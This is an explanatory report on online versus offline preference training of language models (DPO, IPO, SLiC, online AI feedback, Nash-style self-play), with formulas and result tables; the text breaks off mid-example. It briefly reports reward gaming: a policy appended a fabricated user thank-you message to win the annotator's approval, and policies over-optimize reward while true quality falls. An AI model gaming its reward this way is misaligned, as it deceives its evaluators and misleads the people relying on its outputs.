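# Online and Offline Preference Alignment: Google DeepMind's 2024 Studies of the Performance Gap

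## Preference training and the difference between online and offline data

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers collect judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce more responses like the better ones. The original method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 researchers introduced simpler alternatives, now called direct alignment methods, which train on the judgements with an ordinary loss function and no reinforcement learning.

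Preference training is offline when the judgements come from a fixed collection that exists before training starts. It is online when the model writes new responses throughout training and a judge compares them as they appear. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found, surprisingly, that online training gave better models even when both methods started from the same preference data.

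### From example responses to a reward model

A language model can be seen as a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, that assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it to imitate example responses of the kind they want, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Preference training usually starts from a copy of the SFT model and keeps the original as a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how much the copy has changed.

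A model trained by imitation can only be as good as its examples, and good examples are expensive. People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an excellent one. Annotators therefore read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, which gives a preference pair of a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used a typical dataset of 64,000 human choices between several models' summaries of Reddit posts.

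The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a single hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Because each response has a single score, the model ranks all responses in one order and cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If annotators always prefer one response to another, only an infinite difference in score fits their choices exactly.

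To learn the scores, developers commonly take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train this reward model $r_\phi$ to minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward model's loss is small when it scores the winning response in each pair well above the losing one. A related model, the preference model, reads both responses together and predicts which is better without scoring each separately. Zhao and colleagues trained one of each at the same size. The preference model agreed with held-out human choices 73.23% of the time, and the reward model 71.34%.

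### Optimizing the policy, with a penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

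The left-hand term favours responses that the reward model scores highly. The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the two part ways, and $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty has two purposes. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. (Even with the penalty, a policy can go on gaining reward while its true quality falls, which is over-optimization.)

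Both expectations are over the policy's own responses, so the model has to generate text during training. Each token is a discrete choice, and gradients cannot pass through discrete choices. Developers therefore use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well.

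*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the reward model and the KL penalty. It also described a variant in which people keep labelling new samples and the developers periodically retrain the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT project provided evidence that the method works at scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

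### How DPO dropped the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the RLHF objective has a known solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

In words: take the reference policy, boost each response according to its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute, and so the formula had been of little practical use. But one can turn it around and write the reward in terms of the policy:

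$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. This leaves a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only the policy and the reference. Substituting it into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself, and training on this loss is called direct preference optimization (DPO). The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward model's score, and Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward.

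Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the winning response relative to the losing one. The update is large when the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order, and almost zero when it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever a best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward exists, even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem describes only the optimum, so it does not determine where a real run, which has a finite dataset, a network of limited size and a limited number of steps, will stop.

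### Three losses on one quantity

DPO soon had company. Identity preference optimization (IPO) came from Azar and colleagues at DeepMind, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) from Zhao and colleagues at Google. All three losses act on one number per pair, the amount by which training has widened the gap between the winning and losing responses:

$$h_\theta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

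Here $s_\theta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference and $h_\theta = 0$. In the notation of Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, the losses are

$$\text{DPO:}\;\; -\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta) \qquad\quad \text{IPO:}\;\; \Big(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^{2} \qquad\quad \text{SLiC:}\;\; \max(0,\; 1-\beta h_\theta).$$

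Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that these are the standard logistic, squared and hinge losses from binary classification, with $h_\theta$ in place of the classifier's output. A direct alignment method therefore trains the policy to classify pairs of responses, in the hope that a good classifier will also write good responses.

The DPO loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as $h_\theta$ grows, so no finite value of $h_\theta$ minimizes it. Azar and colleagues showed why this is a problem using a case with two possible responses, one of which always wins, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half. DPO drives the winner's probability to 1 whatever the value of $\beta$, even though $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy near the reference. This can easily happen with real datasets, because a response that people prefer 80% of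 the time may well win every comparison if there are only one or two.

IPO's loss is lowest when $h_\theta$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, rather than falling indefinitely as $h_\theta$ grows, and it penalizes overshooting and undershooting that target equally. In the same two-response case, the winner ends with a probability of about 62% at $\beta = 1$ and above 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favors the winner, as intended. The drawback is that every pair has the same target. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), IPO therefore amplifies the signal from pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and dampens it for pairs where one is plainly better.

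SLiC also stops pushing $h_\theta$ higher once it reaches $1/\beta$, where the loss becomes zero, but it does not penalize going further. The version above is a later refinement of the loss of Zhao and colleagues. Their original compared the two responses' log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, and kept the policy close to the SFT model with an extra term that rewarded it for reproducing target summaries. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit the version with reference probabilities to Liu and colleagues.

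Values of $\beta$ do not carry over from one loss to another. Guo and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC in the same set of experiments. The scaling of the IPO target also varies between papers. The formula in the performance-gap study has $\beta/2$, which looks like a mistake, because according to the accompanying text larger values of $\beta$ give stronger regularization, which is true of $1/(2\beta)$ but not $\beta/2$.

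None of the three losses contains the KL divergence. The RLHF penalty is averaged over responses sampled from the current policy, whereas $h_\theta$ is computed only on the responses in the pairs. On a fixed dataset, the loss can therefore look normal while the policy changes greatly on responses outside the dataset. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues found that, in general, the regularization these losses impose offline differs from a KL penalty.

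### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

Guo and colleagues define these two pairs of terms separately in an appendix, though people often use them interchangeably. Let $\pi_{\theta_t}$ be the policy at training step $t$.

- Training is **online** if the two responses come from $\pi_{\theta_t}$ during training and an available judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) then labels them. It is **offline** if the responses and their labels date from before training and stay fixed. The responses may come from any policy at all.
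- Training is **on-policy** if both responses in a pair are samples from $\pi_{\theta_t}$, the policy that the pair is about to update. Otherwise it is **off-policy**, and that includes pairs from an earlier version of the same model.

Whether training is online or offline thus depends on when the data are generated and whether the model gets feedback on its current behaviour, while whether it is on-policy or off-policy depends only on whether the responses follow the current model's distribution. In most experiments, online training is also on-policy and offline training is also off-policy. An exception is when a developer fills half of each batch with new responses from the model, labelled immediately, and the other half with pairs from an old dataset. This training is online because the model gets live feedback on its own output, but off-policy because half the pairs come from elsewhere.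 Guo and colleagues mention this possibility and add that hardly anyone did it at the time.

Under these definitions, if a developer samples every pair from the SFT model and then trains that model on them, the data are on-policy only for the first step. After the first update, the policy is no longer the SFT model, so every later step is off-policy. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish an initial shift, between the model that generated the dataset and the SFT model, from a gradual shift that develops during training. Sampling the pairs from the SFT model removes the initial shift, but the gradual shift occurs with any fixed dataset.

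The initial shift can be large. Guo and colleagues took prompts with responses from GPT-2 Large and generated further responses with the much stronger PaLM 2-S. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probability to the PaLM 2-S responses than to its own, so a model that trains on another model's text learns to rank responses it would seldom write.

### Why offline methods spread in 2023

Offline methods were attractive mostly for practical reasons. A PPO run uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, the SFT reference, and a value network that estimates how well a half-finished response will turn out. Zhao and colleagues estimated that PPO needs four times the policy's parameter memory, while SLiC applied directly to human preference pairs needs only the policy's own. The PPO run they used for comparison also generated about a million responses during training, while direct SLiC generated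 none. Sampling during training is also slow because each batch of responses has to wait for the policy to be updated on the previous batch.

PPO also had a reputation for being unstable and hard to tune. DPO turned the task into supervised learning, which laboratories already knew how to run. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it matched or beat PPO on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Developers could reuse public preference datasets, whereas most could not hire annotators to judge responses during a training run. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still gives simplicity and stability as the method's main advantages.

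The developers of these methods knew about the mismatch between the data and the policy. Rafailov and colleagues advised first fine-tuning on the dataset's winning responses when the model behind the dataset was unavailable, to bring the reference policy closer to the data. When Zhao and colleagues trained on human preference pairs from other models, the summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when they instead sampled responses from their own SFT model and had a preference model label them.

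The gain in quality from training on the model's own samples was less clear. An automatic judge rated the model's summaries above human-written references 82.92% of the time after direct training. With the model's own samples, the rate was 86.21% when a preference model supplied the labels, but only 82.42% when a reward model did. The judge was the same preference model that supplied the labels for the 86.21% result, which biases the comparison in its favor. A developer in 2023 could therefore reasonably conclude that direct training saved resources with little loss of quality.

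### The same-data puzzle

In most of reinforcement learning, an advantage for online training would be unsurprising. A program that learns a video game by playing it tries a move and sees the true score, so it gets information that a log of old games may lack.

In the performance-gap study, Tang and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not apply to RLHF. The score for a new response comes from a reward or preference model, which developers train on the same pairs that an offline method would use directly. No person looks at the new responses. Each new label is calculated from the old ones, so in information-theoretic terms it cannot add information about what people prefer. If anything, there is reason to expect problems, because the labels become less reliable as the policy drifts away from the text the reward model was trained on.

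An ordinary explanation for some online results is that a large judge can add knowledge that the preference dataset lacks. Guo and colleagues mostly used PaLM 2-L to judge the responses of the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. This explanation doesn't apply to the main comparison by Tang and colleagues, where the preference model that guided online training was the same size as the policy and its preference labels came from the dataset that the offline policy used. Online training still performed better, with more computation and a second network but no extra human judgements.

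## Online AI feedback for direct alignment methods

In February 2024, three months before the performance-gap study, Guo and colleagues proposed online AI feedback (OAIF), a way to run DPO, IPO or SLiC online. People cannot label responses as fast as a training run produces them, so OAIF uses a large language model to label them. Human raters strongly preferred the resulting models to models trained offline on human labels. However, the comparison changed both who supplied the labels and when the responses were written, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training online.

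### One training step

Each step uses a prompt from the preference dataset but not the dataset's responses. The current policy writes two responses, sampled at a temperature of 0.9 so that they usually differ. The annotator, a general-purpose language model, receives the prompt, the two responses numbered 1 and 2, and a description of what makes a good response. It then outputs the number of the better one. Guo and colleagues rescale the probabilities that the annotator assigns to "1" and "2" so that they sum to one.

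This labelling procedure comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which found that the order of the responses affects the annotator's choice, especially when the annotator is a small model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested annotators on summaries of Reddit posts and found that Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the human choice 93.80% of the time if the preferred summary came second and 27.53% if it came first. To reduce this bias, Guo and colleagues query the annotator twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. If a response gets 0.9 in second place and 0.4 in first, its average is 0.65 and it wins.

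The winner and loser then go into any of the three direct losses, and the policy takes one gradient step. The next step starts with new responses from the updated policy.

The policy's parameters $\theta$ affect the loss $\ell_\theta$ in two ways. They set the probabilities inside it, and they determine which responses come up for comparison. The full gradient of the expected loss therefore has two terms:

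$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell_\theta\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

OAIF uses only the first term. A stop-gradient on the sampling and labelling steps makes the software treat the pair as fixed data, so the update is the same as an offline method would make on that pair. This avoids the noisy gradient estimates that complicate reinforcement learning. The omitted term would also have the slightly odd effect of shifting probability, regardless of the responses' quality, towards pairs with a low loss, which the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

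Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, regard that effect as useful exploration because it favours pairs that differ a lot. They added the term to DPO, mixed in some newly sampled responses labelled by a reward model, and raised the win rate of Llama-3 8B against the dataset's preferred responses from 39.1% to 47.2%. But their baseline was offline DPO, so the gain could come from the extra term, the new samples, or both. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, found that without an added KL penalty they could guarantee a strongly concave objective only in a small region around the starting model.

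### Which distribution shifts it removes

Training on responses sampled from the current policy at each step, rather than on the dataset's responses, removes both the initial and the gradual shift.

Earlier online versions of DPO, such as iterative DPO, used a reward model to label new responses. Guo and colleagues point out that this leaves a third distribution shift, between the responses the reward model was trained on and those it has to label. Developers could keep retraining the reward model on fresh labels, but this would make the pipeline much more complicated. A general-purpose annotator avoids the problem to the extent that its judgement does not depend on one preference dataset, though it may still judge some kinds of text badly.

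### Online AI labels against offline human labels

Guo and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. In TL;DR, the model summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness and Harmlessness, which use Anthropic's datasets, it replies as an assistant. They used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The policy was the smallest, PaLM 2-XS, after supervised fine-tuning, and the annotator was the largest, PaLM 2-L. Offline training used the human labels that came with each dataset.

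Gemini Pro judged most of the automatic comparisons. Using a different Google model from the annotator was meant to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy for exploiting the annotator's quirks. For the main comparisons, three human raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the model with the higher average score won on that prompt.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
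|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

The online version won clearly in every row. Guo and colleagues do not give the number of prompts, but the percentages closely match small whole-number counts: 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91 for DPO on TL;DR, and 35, 17 and 2 out of 54 for IPO. If those are the real counts, chance cannot plausibly explain the online version's lead, but the size of that lead is less certain. DPO's 63.74% win rate on TL;DR would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the table cannot establish which of the three loss functions gains most from online training.

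During training on TL;DR, offline DPO improved on the SFT model at first, but its win rate fell sharply at around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about step 4,000. The same pattern appeared when PaLM 2-L was the judge. At 128 pairs per step, the offline run had processed about 448,000 pairs before its win rate fell. If its dataset had about 64,000 comparisons, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, it had trained on each pair roughly seven times, while the online run used new pairs at every step.

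Guo and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each method for the human raters, using automatic win rates on held-out prompts and their own inspection. The offline models that the raters saw therefore came from before the worst of the over-optimization, so the drop does not explain why the raters preferred the online models.

They also compared online DPO with two reinforcement learning methods, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLHF used a reward model trained on the human labels. RLAIF differs only in that a language model, here PaLM 2-L, labels the pairs used to train the reward model. Human raters who saw summaries from all four models preferred online DPO's 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%, with ties in the remaining 26%. RLHF and RLAIF also sample from the current policy throughout training, so fresh samples alone were not enough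 to match online DPO.

### How much the annotator contributed

Offline DPO learned from human labels on other models' responses, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on its own responses. Guo and colleagues did not run offline DPO on the original pairs with new labels from PaLM 2-L, which would have been an obvious control. They did repeat the online runs on TL;DR with smaller annotators, keeping the policy at PaLM 2-XS. The last four columns below give online DPO's win rate, with Gemini Pro as judge. The agreement figures come from Lee and colleagues, who measured them on summary pairs where the human annotator expressed high confidence.

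| Annotator | Agreement with human labels | vs SFT model | vs offline DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 62.7% | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 73.8% | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 78.0% | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

On this task, online DPO performed worse than offline DPO trained on human labels when the annotator was PaLM 2-XS or PaLM 2-S. With the large annotator, online DPO performed much better than offline DPO.

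Online training may still have helped when PaLM 2-XS supplied the labels. Nearly two in five of its labels disagreed with the human choice, so the fresh responses may have improved the result while the much worse labels harmed it. PaLM 2-S may offer the fairest comparison in the table, because its agreement with human labels is close to the 73–77% that human annotators reach with each other on this data. With its labels, online and offline training performed almost equally. But agreement on clear-cut pairs is only a rough guide to labelling quality here, because two responses from one policy are often similar in quality. Results also improve far more from PaLM 2-S to PaLM 2-L than a four-point difference in agreement would suggest.

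Human raters saw a smaller disadvantage than Gemini Pro did when online DPO used the weakest annotator, PaLM 2-XS. They gave it a mean score of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

In a second experiment, however, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on the Helpfulness task using a smaller, weaker model, PaLM 2-XS, as the annotator. Online DPO still beat offline DPO 59.44% of the time (89.26% with PaLM 2-L as annotator), so a strong annotator cannot fully explain online DPO's advantage on every task. Judging is usually easier than writing, which may be why a weak model can still give useful feedback to a stronger one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model even improved with its own starting checkpoint as annotator. On helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

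A strong annotator could also have helped more simply, by writing answers for the model to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied the common practice of fine-tuning a model on GPT-3.5's answers and then training it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage usually improved the win rate, often by more than ten points. But for every base model they tried, fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked as well or better, which suggests that the preference stage had largely made up for the weaker GPT-3.5 answers. Their preference pairs were offline, so this is not evidence against online training, but it does suggest a baseline that Guo and colleagues lacked, PaLM 2-XS fine-tuned on answers written by PaLM 2-L.

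The later same-data comparison by Tang and colleagues does not have this confound. Hugging Face, which maintains the open-source training library TRL, also found a clear online advantage without a large annotator. According to its *Online DPO Trainer* documentation, the developers trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR, using labels from a reward model the same size as the policy. GPT-4 preferred the online models' summaries to the reference summaries 54.2%, 74.6% and 79.6% of the time as size increased from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. For offline DPO, the figures were 42.2%, 51.7% and 70.1%.

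### A language model or a reward model as judge

RLAIF and online DPO both used PaLM 2-L's judgement, but in RLAIF that judgement reaches the policy through a reward model, which can lose information. Guo and colleagues were therefore not quite right to argue that, because the source was the same, the feedback was of equal quality and only the learning procedure differed.

Guo and colleagues tested this by training another online DPO model with labels from RLAIF's reward model. It beat RLAIF, so the direct loss worked better than their reinforcement learning procedure when both used the same reward model. But it won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L as the annotator. They attribute this to the third distribution shift, since the reward model stayed fixed while the policy moved away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

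Model size is another possible explanation. The RLAIF setup followed Lee and colleagues, who built their reward models from PaLM 2-XS. If Guo and colleagues did the same, they compared a small judge with a much larger one.

Lee and colleagues had controlled for annotator size by using PaLM 2-XS both to label data for a reward model and to score the policy's responses directly during reinforcement learning. People preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time. Skipping the reward model therefore seems to help on its own, though by less than Guo and colleagues' result suggests.

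### Length, judges and the limits of the evidence

Online DPO produced much longer responses than the other methods, and both people and language models tend to favour length. To check whether length explained the result, Guo and colleagues sorted each model's TL;DR summaries into six groups by length. Online DPO got higher average scores than the other methods at similar lengths. This is good evidence that length doesn't fully explain the result, but the control is imperfect because summaries of similar length from different models may cover different posts.

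The researchers then controlled response length by changing the annotator's instructions on the Helpfulness task. The model trained for helpfulness alone wrote about 120 tokens per response. Telling the annotator to prefer the shorter of two similarly good responses reduced this to about 90, and asking for the more helpful and shorter response reduced it to about 40. Mean human scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26. In the main comparison, the SFT model scored 3.19 and offline DPO scored 3.44, so the 90-token model kept part of the advantage over offline DPO, but the 40-token model lost it. With RLHF, the same change of goal would have required new human labels and a new reward model.

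A policy can also exploit the wording of the instructions. In early Helpfulness runs, the policy learned to follow its answer with a made-up message from the user thanking it for being so helpful. Guo and colleagues stopped this by telling the annotator to count such additions as unhelpful.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison between online and offline DPO with open models: Qwen2-7B as the policy, Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the annotator and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Averaged over three runs, online DPO had the higher win rate over the starting model on all three tasks:

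| Task | Offline DPO, win rate | Online DPO, win rate | Offline DPO, characters | Online DPO, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 67.17% | 78.47% | 160 | 207 |
| Helpfulness | 81.34% | 89.77% | 275 | 654 |
| Harmlessness | 77.91% | 83.55% | 115 | 45 |

The online advantage carried over to another family of models, in a comparison that again pitted AI labels against human labels. On Helpfulness, the responses more than doubled in length, which may account for some of the gain. Longer responses can't explain the gain on Harmlessness, where the online model's responses were less than half as long, about the length of a brief refusal. Online IPO, however, reached 79.74% on Helpfulness, slightly below offline DPO.

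Gemini Pro, the automatic judge, agreed with human preferences on about 70% of pairs across the three tasks, roughly the same as PaLM 2-L. Random mistakes would mostly pull win rates towards 50%, but biases shared by the judge and the annotator could favour the online models. On TL;DR, Gemini Pro judged summaries with the same written criteria that PaLM 2-L had used in training. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from a related language model, including one from the same family. PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro share a developer, but that work does not settle whether they are related closely enough for this to matter, or whether labels carry the bias as generated text does. Human raters confirmed the main result, so doubts about the judge mostly concern the annotator-size test, which relies heavily on Gemini Pro.

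Guo and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. All evaluation prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the experiments did not test how the models behave on requests unlike those in training. Almost all the policies were PaLM 2-XS, and an annotator could be less useful for better models, whose responses are harder to tell apart. The method also needs too many labels for one person to personalize a model, since a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples.

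### From a binary choice to richer feedback

OAIF discards the strength of the annotator's preference, so an average preference of 0.51 produces the same winner and the same update as one of 0.99. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of OAIF and several similar methods.

He and colleagues replaced the comparison with a score for each response, an idea they took from Lee and colleagues. They first tested both kinds of label against human choices. For every annotator they report, scoring two responses separately and picking the higher score agreed with humans more often than asking for a direct comparison. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct on TL;DR, agreement was 74.97% for scoring and 71.35% for comparison. With GPT-4, the two methods were nearly equal on Helpfulness, but on Harmlessness agreement was 79.08% for scoring and 55.64% for comparison.

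This test may understate the accuracy of OAIF's labels, though. He and colleagues handled order bias by measuring agreement in each order and averaging the two percentages. Guo and colleagues average the annotator's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner, which can cancel the bias and produce a correct label where one order alone gives a wrong one.

Their algorithm, direct advantage regression (DAR), samples several responses to each prompt (four in the main experiments) and has the annotator score them. A response's advantage $A(x,y)$ is its score minus the average for that prompt, which the algorithm then normalizes across the batch. The policy trains on all the responses as if they were examples to imitate, each with the weight

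$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y) - \alpha\, s_t(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

Here, as in the direct losses, $s_t(y)$ is how much training has so far raised the log-probability of the response. A response gets more weight if it scores above average, and less if the current policy produces it much more often than the reference does. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current policy in a single update. A cap on the weight stops a few responses from dominating.

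In the same experiments with Qwen2-7B, DAR won 98.27% of comparisons with the starting model on TL;DR, 92.67% on Helpfulness and 85.84% on Harmlessness. It beat online DPO on all three, and its responses on Helpfulness were little more than half as long as online DPO's. Methods that used scores also learned faster, needing three to five times fewer annotations than those that used preferences.

The scores alone did not raise final quality much. RLOO, a simple reinforcement learning method trained on the same scores, finished within two points of online DPO on every task. PPO with those scores did worse than offline DPO on TL;DR and Helpfulness, which He and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's sensitivity to tuning. DAR's higher win rates therefore seem to come more from its update rule than from the switch to scores.

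More recent work keeps the online annotator but questions how much to rely on it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as plentiful but systematically biased, and combines them with a small number of human labels. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) addresses the cost of annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 comments in detail on a limited number of alignment research plans, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 uses these comments to judge its own plans better during training. The paper treats training directly on Opus's scores as the upper limit on performance, because querying such a strong model for every response would be impractical.

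## What the training objective becomes when the model supplies its own samples

Guo and colleagues used online sampling to get better pairs for an unchanged loss. But with IPO, changing the source of the responses also changes the objective. In March 2024, Calandriello and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that offline IPO trains a policy to produce responses that are preferred to those in the dataset, while online IPO trains it to produce responses that are preferred to its own current ones.

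### From a fixed opponent to a moving one

Let $\mu$ be the policy behind the dataset, and let $p(y \succ \mu)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. With unlimited data, offline IPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ\mu)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ is the regularization strength, called $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. This is the RLHF objective with the win rate against the dataset as the reward, so the solution has the same form as before:

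$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\mu)/\tau\big).$$

The choice of $\mu$ matters even though the IPO loss has the same target for every pair. A response can win some comparisons and lose others, so the policy cannot hit the target on all of them. Azar and colleagues proved that the policy minimizes the loss when the gap $h$ between two responses equals the difference in their win rates against $\mu$, divided by $\tau$. This solution is unique if $\mu$ and the reference cover the same responses, a condition real datasets do not meet.

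In online IPO, the current policy writes both responses and a preference model labels them. Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big).$$

The policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation is a condition the policy must meet, not a formula for computing it. A policy that meets this condition is a fixed point, where the average update is zero.

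### A game against itself

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) described a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the chance that its response wins, minus $\tau$ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus $\tau$ times the opponent's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and Calandriello and colleagues showed that the equilibrium policy is the fixed point of online IPO. Without the KL terms, no other policy could beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

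One reason to want such a policy is that groups of people can have circular preferences. Munos and colleagues imagine three responses and three equally large groups of people, each with a firm opinion about only one pair of responses. Overall, each response beats one rival two-thirds of the time and loses to the other two-thirds of the time. The equilibrium policy chooses each response a third of the time. A policy that only maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward always picks the same response, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which one.

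The connection to online IPO goes beyond the fixed point. Expanding the loss on one pair gives

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 = h^2 - \frac{h}{\tau} + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

The label affects only the middle term, because $h^2$ is the same whichever response wins. When both responses come from $\pi$, the average gradient of $h^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty, and the middle term supplies the push towards responses that win. Up to a positive constant, the average update is

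$$\sum_{y}\big(p(y\succ\pi)-\tau\,s(y)\big)\,\nabla\pi(y),$$

where $s(y)$, as before, is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y$. This is also the update for self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. It means that online IPO has a genuine KL penalty, which the same loss lacks on a fixed dataset.

Online DPO lacks this connection to the game. With only two possible responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if each response wins half the time.

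### A three-response example

In an example invented for this report, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and $\tau = 0.1$. A and B each beat C 90% of the time, and A beats B 80% of the time. The dataset policy is poor because it generates C 98% of the time and A and B only 1% each.

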